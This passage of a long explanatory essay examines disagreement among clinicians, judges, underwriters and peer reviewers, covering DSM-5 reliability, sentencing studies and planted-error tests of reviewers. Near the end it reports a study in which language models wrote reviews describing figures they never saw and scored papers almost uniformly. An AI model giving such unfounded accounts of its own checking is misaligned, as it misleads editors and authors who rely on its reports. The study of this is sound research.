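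| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Second clinician makes it if the first did | Second clinician makes it if the first did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 81% | 3% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 82% | 15% |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 68% | 12% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 60% | 14% |
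| Major depression | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 50% | 22% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 36% | 16% |

A patient whom one clinician diagnosed with major depression had only an even chance of getting the same diagnosis from a second. For a proposed new disorder combining mild anxiety and mild depression, kappa was about zero in adults, so the first clinician's diagnosis did not help predict the second's.

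DSM-5 kept the previous edition's criteria for major depression, so the revision of the manual cannot explain that result. Regier and colleagues suspect that patients with several disorders caused much of the problem. Suppose one clinician diagnoses a patient with PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem, while another thinks that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. At the Houston centre, at least one clinician diagnosed PTSD in 37 of the 39 patients recruited for a mild brain injury. Such disagreement resembles the disagreement over forced choices that Ward and colleagues had described, except that clinicians could now record several disorders and disagreed about how many to record.

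Agreement also varied between centres. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and for borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. For a new childhood diagnosis for severe, persistent irritability, kappa was 0.49 at a centre with mostly inpatients but only 0.06 and 0.11 at two centres with mostly outpatients. Regier and colleagues think the disorder is easier to recognise when it is severe and staff can watch a child for longer. The national figure for a diagnosis can therefore be a poor guide to agreement at a particular clinic.

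*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* (2013), an editorial published with the results, points out that clinicians had to diagnose patients after one interview, with little information from other sources. A clinician who sees a patient repeatedly can correct a first impression. The trials did not measure how much this helps.

### How much agreement is enough

Before the results came out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, including the chair of the DSM-5 task force, had written that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal, one between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, and anything above 0.6 would be cause for celebration. They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine, and gave three examples in which doctors had examined the same patients separately. The kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for anaemia judged by the colour of the inner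 eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for the findings of pelvic examinations.

Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012). In the DSM-III trials, Spitzer and Williams had used the phrase "good agreement" only for kappas above 0.7. The overall kappa for patients who had two separate interviews was 0.66, and the three letter writers took this as proof that ordinary clinicians could reach at least 0.6. They added that the researchers who studied children's skin infections had called their own result "poor".

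Kraemer replied in print that the DSM-III figures were probably inflated. Clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to enter, and the organisers had trusted them to report every result and not to confer. The samples were also small. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses had 25 or more cases, and four perfect kappas of 1.00 were based on three or fewer cases each. For mood disorders, one of the three larger groups, Kraemer gives a kappa of 0.59, well below the 0.83 that Boberg and colleagues take from the manual.

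The reply casts doubt on 0.66 as a benchmark, but the comparison with medicine does not show that 0.28 is good enough. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient looks anaemic can order a blood count, whereas a psychiatrist who is unsure about depression may start treatment based on the interview. Three examples are also too few to establish what is normal in medicine.

Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* suggests that the task force unfairly lowered its standard for reliability, since kappas above 0.7 had once been used as proof that DSM-III worked. The standard had certainly dropped, but the task force announced the new one before it had any results to excuse. The label for kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 also varied, from "questionable" in the published results to questionable but acceptable in Psychiatric News (2012), the association's newspaper.

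### One interview or two

The design of the older trials also made agreement easier. In the DSM-III trials, both clinicians rated the same interview for about a third of the patients. In the DSM-IV trials of the 1990s, pairs of clinicians often rated the same videotape. As Psychiatric News explains, this removes disagreement that arises because a patient comes across differently on different days. It also removes differences in interviewing. If the interviewer never asks about panic attacks, neither clinician will hear about them, and the two will agree that the patient has no panic disorder.

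In *Method Matters* (2015), Michael Chmielewski and colleagues tested both designs on patients from one study, using the same DSM-IV criteria and the same structured interview, which fixes the questions in advance. The mean kappa across diagnoses was 0.80 when a second clinician listened to a recording (49 patients) and 0.47 when a second clinician conducted a new interview (218 patients). The 0.80 is similar to the results for DSM-IV and the 0.47 to those for DSM-5, so the change of design may explain much of the apparent decline in reliability between the two editions.

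Patients' questionnaire answers about their symptoms were highly stable between the interviews, and patients whose answers did change were no more likely to get a different diagnosis. Ward and colleagues had likewise attributed only a small share of disagreement to patients. Patients may still have described themselves consistently on paper but not in conversation.

Shared recordings show whether clinicians interpret the same information in the same way. But a patient who moves to another clinic will have a new interview, so the lower figure, from separate interviews, is the relevant one.

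Structured interviews probably help. A review by Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, covers studies that gave people such interviews twice. According to HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026), the pooled kappa from 46 studies with 8,146 participants was 0.69, higher than for most diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials. But results varied so much across studies that no particular clinic can count on a kappa of 0.69. Xie and colleagues conclude that a fixed structure may not be enough to make diagnoses consistent.

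Clinicians also disagree when they are given identical information. Boberg and colleagues sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose from 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Agreement was no better among doctors with more years of experience.

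As with the biopsy slides, the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. For a case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors chose that diagnosis, so two doctors picked at random would agree about 88% of the time. For one case of schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, so two doctors would agree only about a third of the time. Doctors disagreed most on the four of the nine cases that were schizophrenia or a related disorder.

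Boberg and colleagues did not tell the doctors to work through the official criteria, so the result reflects how doctors diagnose by habit, not how well they could agree if they followed the criteria. In the schizophrenia case, which divided the doctors, many seem to have gone by the most conspicuous symptoms instead of the rules. ICD-10 ranks schizophrenia above obsessive–compulsive disorder, so a doctor who recognises both is supposed to diagnose schizophrenia.

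### Agreement on a category that predicts little

If every doctor followed that ranking, agreement would rise, but this would not show that the ranking is medically right. Psychiatrists call a diagnosis valid if the patients who receive it have something important in common, such as the course of their illness, their response to treatment, a family history or a laboratory finding. Regier and colleagues use fever to show that a diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Doctors with thermometers will agree almost perfectly about who has a fever, but the group will include people with influenza, malaria and infected wounds, who need different treatments.

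Low reliability limits validity. If clinicians' errors are unrelated to a later outcome, the correlation between a diagnosis and that outcome cannot exceed the square root of the diagnosis's reliability. In the DSM-5 trials, reliability was 0.28 for major depression and 0.78 for dementia, so the limits are √0.28, or 0.53, and √0.78, or 0.88. High reliability raises this limit but does not ensure that the diagnosis predicts the outcome.

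Anyone who writes diagnostic criteria to increase agreement may be tempted to do so by discarding information. DSM-III had a strict hierarchy in which a diagnosis of major depression, for example, ruled out a separate diagnosis of an anxiety disorder, so clinicians could not disagree about the second disorder. A large American population survey then showed how much useful clinical information the hierarchy would lose, and later editions dropped many of its exclusions. That decision is part of the reason the DSM-5 trials had patients with several diagnoses, who caused so much disagreement.

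Merging categories can have a similar effect. Boberg and colleagues counted the subtypes of schizophrenia as one diagnosis, and agreement would have been lower if they had kept them separate. DSM-5 combined autism, Asperger's disorder and related conditions into one diagnosis, which had a kappa of 0.69. Whether such a merger is worthwhile depends on whether the subtypes differ in ways that matter for treatment, which kappa does not measure.

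Clinicians can disagree even about a broad diagnosis such as major depression. The editorial on the DSM-5 trials describes a category that ranges from gravely disabled patients to many people who never seek treatment. The severity of symptoms helps predict who will benefit specifically from antidepressants, and accompanying anxiety makes the drugs much less effective, but the criteria don't separate patients by severity or anxiety. Even if all clinicians applied the criteria identically, they would still give the same diagnosis to patients who respond very differently to the same drug. The DSM-5 work group tried to separate out some of the anxious patients by proposing the mixed anxiety and depression diagnosis, but clinicians agreed on it no more often than they would by chance.

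## Differences between judges, underwriters and officials on like cases

Boberg and colleagues in effect carried out a noise audit of psychiatry when they sent the same written cases to more than a thousand doctors. Courts, insurers and government agencies have at least as much reason to want one, because they assign each case to one person out of many, and normally nobody finds out what the others would have decided.

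A noise audit would show how far officials differ. The other main method, comparing their averages on randomly assigned real cases, can miss the differences entirely. Suppose one judge gives eight years for every bank robbery and two for every fraud, while a colleague does the reverse. If both hear equal numbers of each, both average five years. Yet every defendant would have received six years more or six years less from the other judge. All the noise in this example is pattern noise, which does not show up in the averages. For this reason Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, who studied sentencing in American federal courts, treat differences in judges' averages as only the visible part of a larger disparity.

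### Federal judges and identical defendants

Fifty federal trial judges from Connecticut, New York and Vermont agreed in 1974 to sentence the same defendants on paper for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). The judges received presentence reports, which probation officers prepare on people awaiting sentence. Twenty of the reports came from real cases of familiar kinds, with names and places changed.

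In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. Even without the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case, that disagreement remained in 12 cases. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Parole would have narrowed the gap in time served, since the defendant could have applied for it after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. But parole could not remove the disparity when one judge would choose prison and another probation.

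The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, and a few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges took less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge therefore looked separately at eight cases involving offences that most of the judges knew well, and at judges with more than five years on the federal bench. Sentences in both groups varied about as widely as in the full sample. The experiment also removed one source of disagreement, because in real courts different probation officers may describe similar defendants differently.

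Neither experience nor regular discussion brought judges closer together. In one of the New York districts, judges routinely consulted two colleagues before passing sentence. Each had attended such meetings for at least two years, yet they still differed widely when they sentenced the paper defendants alone. The meetings had not given them a common standard, though they may well have moderated individual sentences, which the experiment did not test.

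Almost every judge was harsher than most colleagues in some cases and milder in others. A few judges were consistently severe or lenient, but they contributed little to the overall disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge could not measure that contribution exactly, because the sentences combined prison, probation and fines, which have no common unit.

### How much of the disagreement is severity

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports a national survey in which interviewers gave federal judges 16 short descriptions of bank robbers and fraudsters and asked how long each offender should actually serve. The main analysis covers 208 judges. According to UChicago News, they all chose prison in only three of the 16 cases. In a case where the average term was 1.1 years, one judge chose 15 years.

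Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use this survey in *Noise* to show how disagreement divides into level noise and pattern noise. Readers can calculate the same division from the prison-time figures that Clancy and colleagues published.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% | 3,316 |
| Differences between judges' average sentences | 21% | 116 |
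| Judges' different responses to particular cases | 34% | 12 |

A mean square is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it. The 12 in the last row is the square of the pattern noise in years. It includes occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each offender only once. The 116 needs a correction because, even if all judges were equally severe overall, their averages over 16 cases would differ by chance, and the mean square for judges would be about 12. The excess over 12 comes from real differences in severity, counted 16 times because each judge passed 16 sentences.

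level noise² = (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5, so level noise is about 2.5 years

pattern noise² = 12, so pattern noise is about 3.5 years

system noise² = 6.5 + 12 = 18.5, so system noise is about 4.3 years

The average sentence was seven years. Pattern noise makes up 65% of the squared total, so comparing only the judges' averages would have missed about two-thirds of that total. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, reports that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. If sentences followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.3 years, that difference would be nearly five years. A few very long sentences, like the 15 years above, probably explain the gap, because squaring gives them extra weight in the standard deviation.

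Much of the pattern noise came from judges' settled opinions. Their largest disagreement, over how much worse bank robbery is than fraud, accounts for 11.7 of the 34 percentage points of pattern noise in the table. Together with disagreements over five other features, such as the offender's record and the money involved, it accounts for 22.8 points, or 67%. If the pattern noise had been random, these six features would have accounted for about 40% of it, because they use six of the 15 independent comparisons that 16 cases allow.

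Each description contained only seven facts, and judges might agree more if they knew more. Clancy and colleagues reply that earlier studies found that judges and parole officials relied on about five factors at most. But the researchers too regard their figures as indications, not precise measures, of disparity in real courts.

### A six-hour exam in Poland

A judge who spends a few minutes sentencing an invented offender has little reason to think hard, and the criminologist Andrzej Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk". *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), by Uhl and Justin Pickett, uses a Polish exam for early-career judges. The exam includes a 390-minute exercise in which all candidates sentence the same offender from a detailed file. They have good reason to be careful because the result affects their careers.

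For one offender, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. Two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of sentence about 39% of the time (0.54² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.05²). For one theft, some candidates dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine of about the price of six Big Macs, while others imposed four months in prison.

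Inattention is very unlikely to explain these differences. Inexperience might, though experience made no difference among American judges in 1974. Candidates had a reason to write what they thought an examiner would expect, which should have brought their answers closer together. Each candidate sentenced only one offender, so the exam measures total noise but cannot show whether some candidates were severe in general or only towards this offender.

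### Insurers and research assessors

The best-known noise audit outside the courts took place at an insurance company. Underwriters each set premiums for the same risks, and claims adjusters each valued the same claims. For each pair of employees, the auditors divided the difference between the two figures by the average of the two. Premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by 6,000/11,000, or 55%.

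*How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, reports that underwriters differed in their judgments, as did claims adjusters, whose median difference was 43%. The 828 executives who estimated how much such judgments would differ typically expected about 10%. These differences matter because an insurer loses customers if a premium is too high and loses money on claims if it is too low.

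Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do not name the company and have not published the files or the individual quotes. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the 55% figure, or check whether the files contained everything an underwriter would normally ask for and whether a few odd cases produced much of the disagreement. The result does fit what other audits have found.

*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) estimates, in its most detailed model, that judges accounted for 60% of the variation in ratings of published papers and the papers themselves for 8%. As with the grant proposals, the papers' share would be larger in a sample that included more bad ones. But if much of the judges' 60% comes from some judges habitually rating more harshly than others, organisers could correct for it as the NeurIPS chairs did.

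### Real cases assigned at random

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how American officials decided similar asylum claims. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants, who could not choose their judge, had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

But as with Starch and Elliott's marks, the gap between the two extremes exaggerates the disagreement. If 20 officials each decided 100 claims by exactly the same standard, and half of all claims met it, the highest and lowest grant rates would typically be about 19 points apart by chance alone. The 83-point gap in Miami is far larger, but news reports often present much smaller gaps as proof of unequal treatment. Cases may also differ between judges if, for instance, one hears mainly applicants in detention. Comparing applicants from one country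 in one court reduces this problem, and random assignment of cases removes it.

A range of grant rates also does not show how many people the differences affect. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) estimated this for American disability benefits, using the fact that offices assign claims to examiners largely at random. About 23% of applicants were marginal, meaning that a lenient examiner would approve them and a strict one would refuse them. Differences in overall strictness would not have changed the decision for the other 77%.

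Large caseloads can also reveal some pattern noise. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan used the random assignment of felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, to compare how much more often each judge imprisoned Black defendants than white ones. They simulated how much this gap would vary between judges if race played no part in sentencing. The real gaps varied more than the simulated ones, so at least some judges responded to race differently from others. The method works for a broad group such as Black defendants, because every judge sees many of them, but it cannot detect that two judges would disagree about one unusual defendant.

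Appeal courts offer a way around this, because several judges vote on the same real case. Henrik Sigstad used more than 2,900 such cases from five legal settings to test whether judges who are usually stricter than their colleagues are stricter in every case (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026). In two Brazilian courts and the US Supreme Court, roughly 36 to 47% of cases had at least one usually strict judge voting more leniently than a usually lenient colleague. Real decisions thus contain pattern noise that averages would hide, even when judges can discuss the case with one another.

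Sigstad nevertheless concludes that random assignment is sound for its most common use in economics, estimating the effects of prison or bail by comparing defendants assigned to strict and lenient judges. Such studies average over thousands of cases, and the exceptions to the usual ranking biased the estimates very little. The exceptions still matter to an individual defendant, who has only one case.

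### What sentencing guidelines changed

Findings like those of 1974 helped persuade Congress to limit judges' discretion. Federal guidelines that took effect on 1 November 1987 set a narrow range of sentences for each case, based on a few facts, chiefly the offence and the offender's record. Judges could depart from the range only for limited reasons. The Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* made the guidelines advisory.

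*Noise* reports that two typical judges' average sentences for comparable caseloads differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, before the mandatory guidelines, and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, after they took effect. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also cite a study by the legal scholar Crystal Yang, which found that a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge did under the mandatory guidelines, and that this difference doubled once the guidelines became advisory.

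The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges in the same city by how far their sentences were, on average, above or below the guideline minimum. Using the minimum as a baseline accounts for some judges hearing more serious cases. In most of the cities, the differences between judges had grown since *Booker*.

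Other things also changed in these years, such as the kinds of crime federal prosecutors pursued. But the differences between judges shrank when the rules tightened and grew when they loosened, so the rules are the most likely cause of both changes.

These figures all compare averages and so leave out most pattern noise. The guidelines may have reduced pattern noise even more than level noise, because they settled how much worse a robbery is than a fraud, the question that had divided the judges most in 1981. Nobody has repeated the 1981 survey under the guidelines to check. The guidelines may also have moved some of the variation from judges to prosecutors. If the charge largely determines the sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge has more influence over the sentence, and a comparison of judges would not reveal differences between prosecutors.

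### Parole decisions before and after meals

The most famous evidence of occasion noise in court is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight experienced Israeli judges whose day had two meal breaks. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at its end. After the break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and his colleagues suggest that judges who have made many decisions in a row tend to choose the easier option of refusing.

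*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper, cites both the study and the main criticism of it, that the order of cases was not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to be heard at the end of a session. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, and refusals about five. A judge who wants to eat on time will avoid starting a case that looks long when the break is near, so the last cases before a meal will be mostly short ones, which are mostly refusals. In Glöckner's simulations, this habit produced part of the decline without any effect of hunger or fatigue, but it could not easily account for all of it.

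Tiredness may still affect judges, but a fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a credible estimate of its effect. The parole study neither compared repeat decisions on the same case nor randomized the order of cases, so it cannot measure occasion noise properly.

Other researchers have looked for influences unrelated to the order of cases. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, and a football result cannot affect which children appear in court. Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* describes French research in which criminal courts with lay jurors passed longer sentences the day after television news covered crime. It also reports that American asylum judges seemed to expect a good case after a bad one, so one applicant's result affected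 the next applicant's chances. This evidence for occasion noise is better than the parole study's, and the effects are much smaller than a swing of 65 points.

### Discretion and the luck of the draw

Many lawyers reject the idea that differences between judges are errors. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a research group that publishes federal sentencing data, argues that justice requires judges to consider everything about a case and that no set of rules can replace their individual judgment. It also argues that a fair court should not treat similar cases in widely different ways. *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), from the legal blog Simple Justice, questions whether judges' disagreements should be called noise.

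In 1974, judges considered the same file on one bank robber, and some chose a sentence of five years while others chose 15 or more. The need to judge each case individually may justify different sentences for two robbers, but it can't explain this disagreement, because in a noise audit every judge has the same facts about the same person.

A better defence is that reasonable judges differ about what punishment is for. In the 1981 survey, Clancy and colleagues asked judges for the main purpose of some of their sentences, and a majority named the same one in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate. The law at the time allowed both aims, so neither group was making a mistake.

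But a defendant does not choose the judge and usually cannot go to another one for a sentence. By contrast, someone who dislikes an insurer's quote can ask another insurer, and a patient can often get a second opinion. Higher courts do not normally replace a lawful sentence just because another judge would have passed a different one. Partridge and Eldridge write that the sentence "shouldn't depend on which judge he gets". A legislature that wants to respect this principle can decide which sentencing aim comes first for which offences, and leave judges to weigh the facts. If it chooses badly, every defendant will suffer from the same bad choice, but the public can at least see the choice and argue about it.

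Those who defend discretion also assume that judges know when they are departing from their colleagues. Uhl points out that a judge can be the harshest in a district without realising it, because each judge assumes the others do much the same. Such a judge has never considered whether the extra severity is justified.

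## Reviewers tested against planted errors and later results

Researchers can check peer reviewers' judgments in two ways. They can plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers find, or they can wait some years and see what became of the work that reviewers rated highly. Studies of sentencing can't show which judge was right, because nobody has a correct sentence to compare with. A planted error is also a firmer standard than an exam board's seed item, because researchers made it wrong on purpose, while the correct mark for a seed item depends on the opinion of senior examiners.

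### Errors planted in medical papers

William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who sent back reviews found about a third of the major errors on average. Of these reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) ran a similar test at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers (Smith, 1997, *Peer review*). The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

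The largest test, reported by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, used 607 BMJ reviewers and three published trials of ways to organise clinical work. The researchers disguised the trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the trial had not assigned people to treatments purely by chance. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

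A reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding every error. The three papers all deserved rejection. 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second, although they had found only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average. Some may have stopped looking once they had seen enough to reject it.

That defence does not apply to the reviewers who failed to reject. They found fewer errors than the others, and under 40% of them spotted the biased randomization, compared with over 60% of those who rejected. Similarly, Baxt's reviewers who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection had found 39%. So reviewers who let a bad paper through had mostly overlooked its faults rather than judged them acceptable. A journal that asks for revisions needs a list of faults as well as a verdict, since authors are unlikely to fix what no reviewer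 mentions.

Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than authors' own errors. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 unplanted discrepancies in a clinical trial report. However, the readers were not reviewing the report for a journal, and 39 discrepancies are a lot to list.

### What a day of training adds

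The BMJ reviewers took part in a randomized trial of training. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to work through at home, and a third received no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) gives the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found afterwards.

| | Second paper, 2 to 3 months after training | Third paper, about 6 months later |
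|---|---|---|
| Home package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

At first, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Both trained groups found more errors in that paper than in the second, but the untrained group improved more. These results are compatible with either a small lasting benefit or none. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

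Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. For the second paper, 92% of reviewers given the home package and 84% of those given the workshop recommended rejection, compared with 76% of those without training. Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so harsher reviewers would have looked better even if they were no better at telling good papers from bad. The trained reviewers did find more errors, which suggests that their judgment improved somewhat. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to include a sound paper and count how many reviewers rejected it. Radiologists are similarly judged by how many healthy women they recall as well as by how many cancers they find.

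Reviewers themselves expected more from the training. About four in five people in each trained group thought that their reviews would get better.

### Language models given similar tasks

Several researchers have tested language models this way. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, found the fewest, 30. Between them, the systems found 93.

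All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statements about pre-registration (filing a study plan before collecting data) and about having reported every measure. The remaining text doesn't contradict itself, so a reader has to know what should be there to notice the omission. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, but no human reviewers took the test.

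The 71% also depends on how hard Litvak made the test. The errors in the first version were so basic that it quickly became too easy for the models, and Litvak made later versions harder partly by deleting text instead of altering it. A language model decided which comments matched which planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

The test did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 a paper. At most a small fraction of these can have been about the ten errors planted in each paper, and the others may describe real faults in the original papers or imaginary ones. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the seven or eight people who reviewed a typical paper together raised 27 distinct issues. Systems that made more comments generally found more planted errors. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made over 3,600 comments. Many must be duplicates,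 but an editor who wanted all 93 errors would still have to check a great many comments.

Other tests give much lower figures. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one inserted error that invalidated a key claim. The models had to identify the passage that contained the error. GPT-5, the best of the five but now more than a year old, succeeded 39.1% of the time when it could name ten passages and 19.2% when it could name three.

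*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models. Alharbi inserted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, and each error contradicted evidence still in the paper. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. The models' scores also depended little on paper quality. Given only the text, they gave every group of papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

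Alharbi's figures do not contradict Litvak's, because Alharbi tested much weaker models. They show that a model can write a plausible review of a paper without having checked it, and that the model's instructions can be part of the problem.

| Test | Who looked for the errors | Material | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 reviewers | Invented drug trial, 10 major errors | About 34% on average |
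| Godlee and colleagues | 221 reviewers | Medical paper, 8 errors | 25% (median) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 reviewers at the start | Three medical trials, 9 major errors each | 29% to 33% on average |
| Litvak | Models and commercial tools | Ten psychology papers, 10 errors each | 30% to 71% |
| Xi and colleagues | Five models, ten guesses each | 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, 1 error each | 20% to 39% |
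| Alharbi | Two older models | 55 machine-learning papers, 145 errors | 12%, or 22% with the checking instruction |

The best models may well outperform people at this task now, but the last column of the table cannot establish that, because none of these studies gave people and models the same papers. The errors differed in kind and difficulty. The medical reviewers wrote ordinary reviews, in which a person tends to mention the main problems and leave out the rest, while Xi's models only had to look for errors. The table also compares the best of several systems with an average reviewer, although Godlee's best reviewers found five of eight errors, or 63%.

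Journals also use more than one reviewer. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of noticing any given error, three independent reviewers would together find 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the errors. Suppose instead that half the errors are conspicuous, with a 55% chance of being noticed by each reviewer, and half are obscure, with a 5% chance. One reviewer still finds 30% on average, but three find only 53%, because they mostly find the same conspicuous ones. Litvak's systems had the same limitation, as all of them missed the seven omissions.

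### Fingerprint examiners who knew it was a test

Experts do not always miss this much. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners, who decide whether a mark from a crime scene and a known person's print came from the same finger. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs from a pool of 744, and the researchers knew the true source of every print.

Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people (0.1%). They wrongly ruled out a match in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same person (7.5%). Five examiners made all the false matches, and 85% of examiners missed at least one true match.

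These rates are low partly because examiners could call a comparison inconclusive, which did not count as an error. Examiners also seem to require much stronger evidence to declare a match than to rule one out, which makes sense when a false match could help convict an innocent person. No two examiners made the same false match, so the six errors were noise rather than a shared bias, and an independent second examination would have caught them all.

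But the examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested. Weak examiners may have stayed away, and those who took part may have been more careful than on a busy day at work. The 0.1% is better evidence of what willing examiners can achieve than of how often errors occur in real cases.

The reviewers in the BMJ trial may also have differed from ordinary reviewers in skill and effort. Fewer than half of the people Schroter and colleagues considered for the trial took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). If the volunteers were better than average and still missed two-thirds of the major errors, ordinary reviewers probably miss more. However, the volunteers knew the papers were part of a study and were not paid, so some may not have tried very hard. Godlee's test provides a partial check on this,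 because one group of reviewers did not know they were in a study. The groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they found.

A journal could avoid the problem by hiding planted errors in reviewers' normal work, as exam boards do with seed items, but it would be deceiving people who review for free.

### Whether review scores predict citations

Besides finding errors, reviewers judge whether a paper is important, and researchers have to wait to see whether that judgment was right. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited each submission. They used the logarithm of the number of citations so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

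Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' average score and later citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not at identifying strong ones.

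Selection at the cut-off explains part of this difference, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. Suppose scores and the logarithm of citations follow bell curves, their correlation across all submissions is 0.30, and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter by score. The correlation is 0.22 among the rejected papers, as observed, but only 0.15 among the accepted ones, even though reviewers judge both groups equally well.

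The actual correlation of 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so the narrow range of scores probably does not fully explain the low figure. Selection could also have weakened the correlation in a second way. The conference did not accept papers on scores alone, and a paper with a mediocre score usually got in because someone saw a particular merit in it. If that merit later attracted citations, low-scoring accepted papers would have done better than their scores implied. This effect would not occur among the rejected papers, which include no such exceptions.

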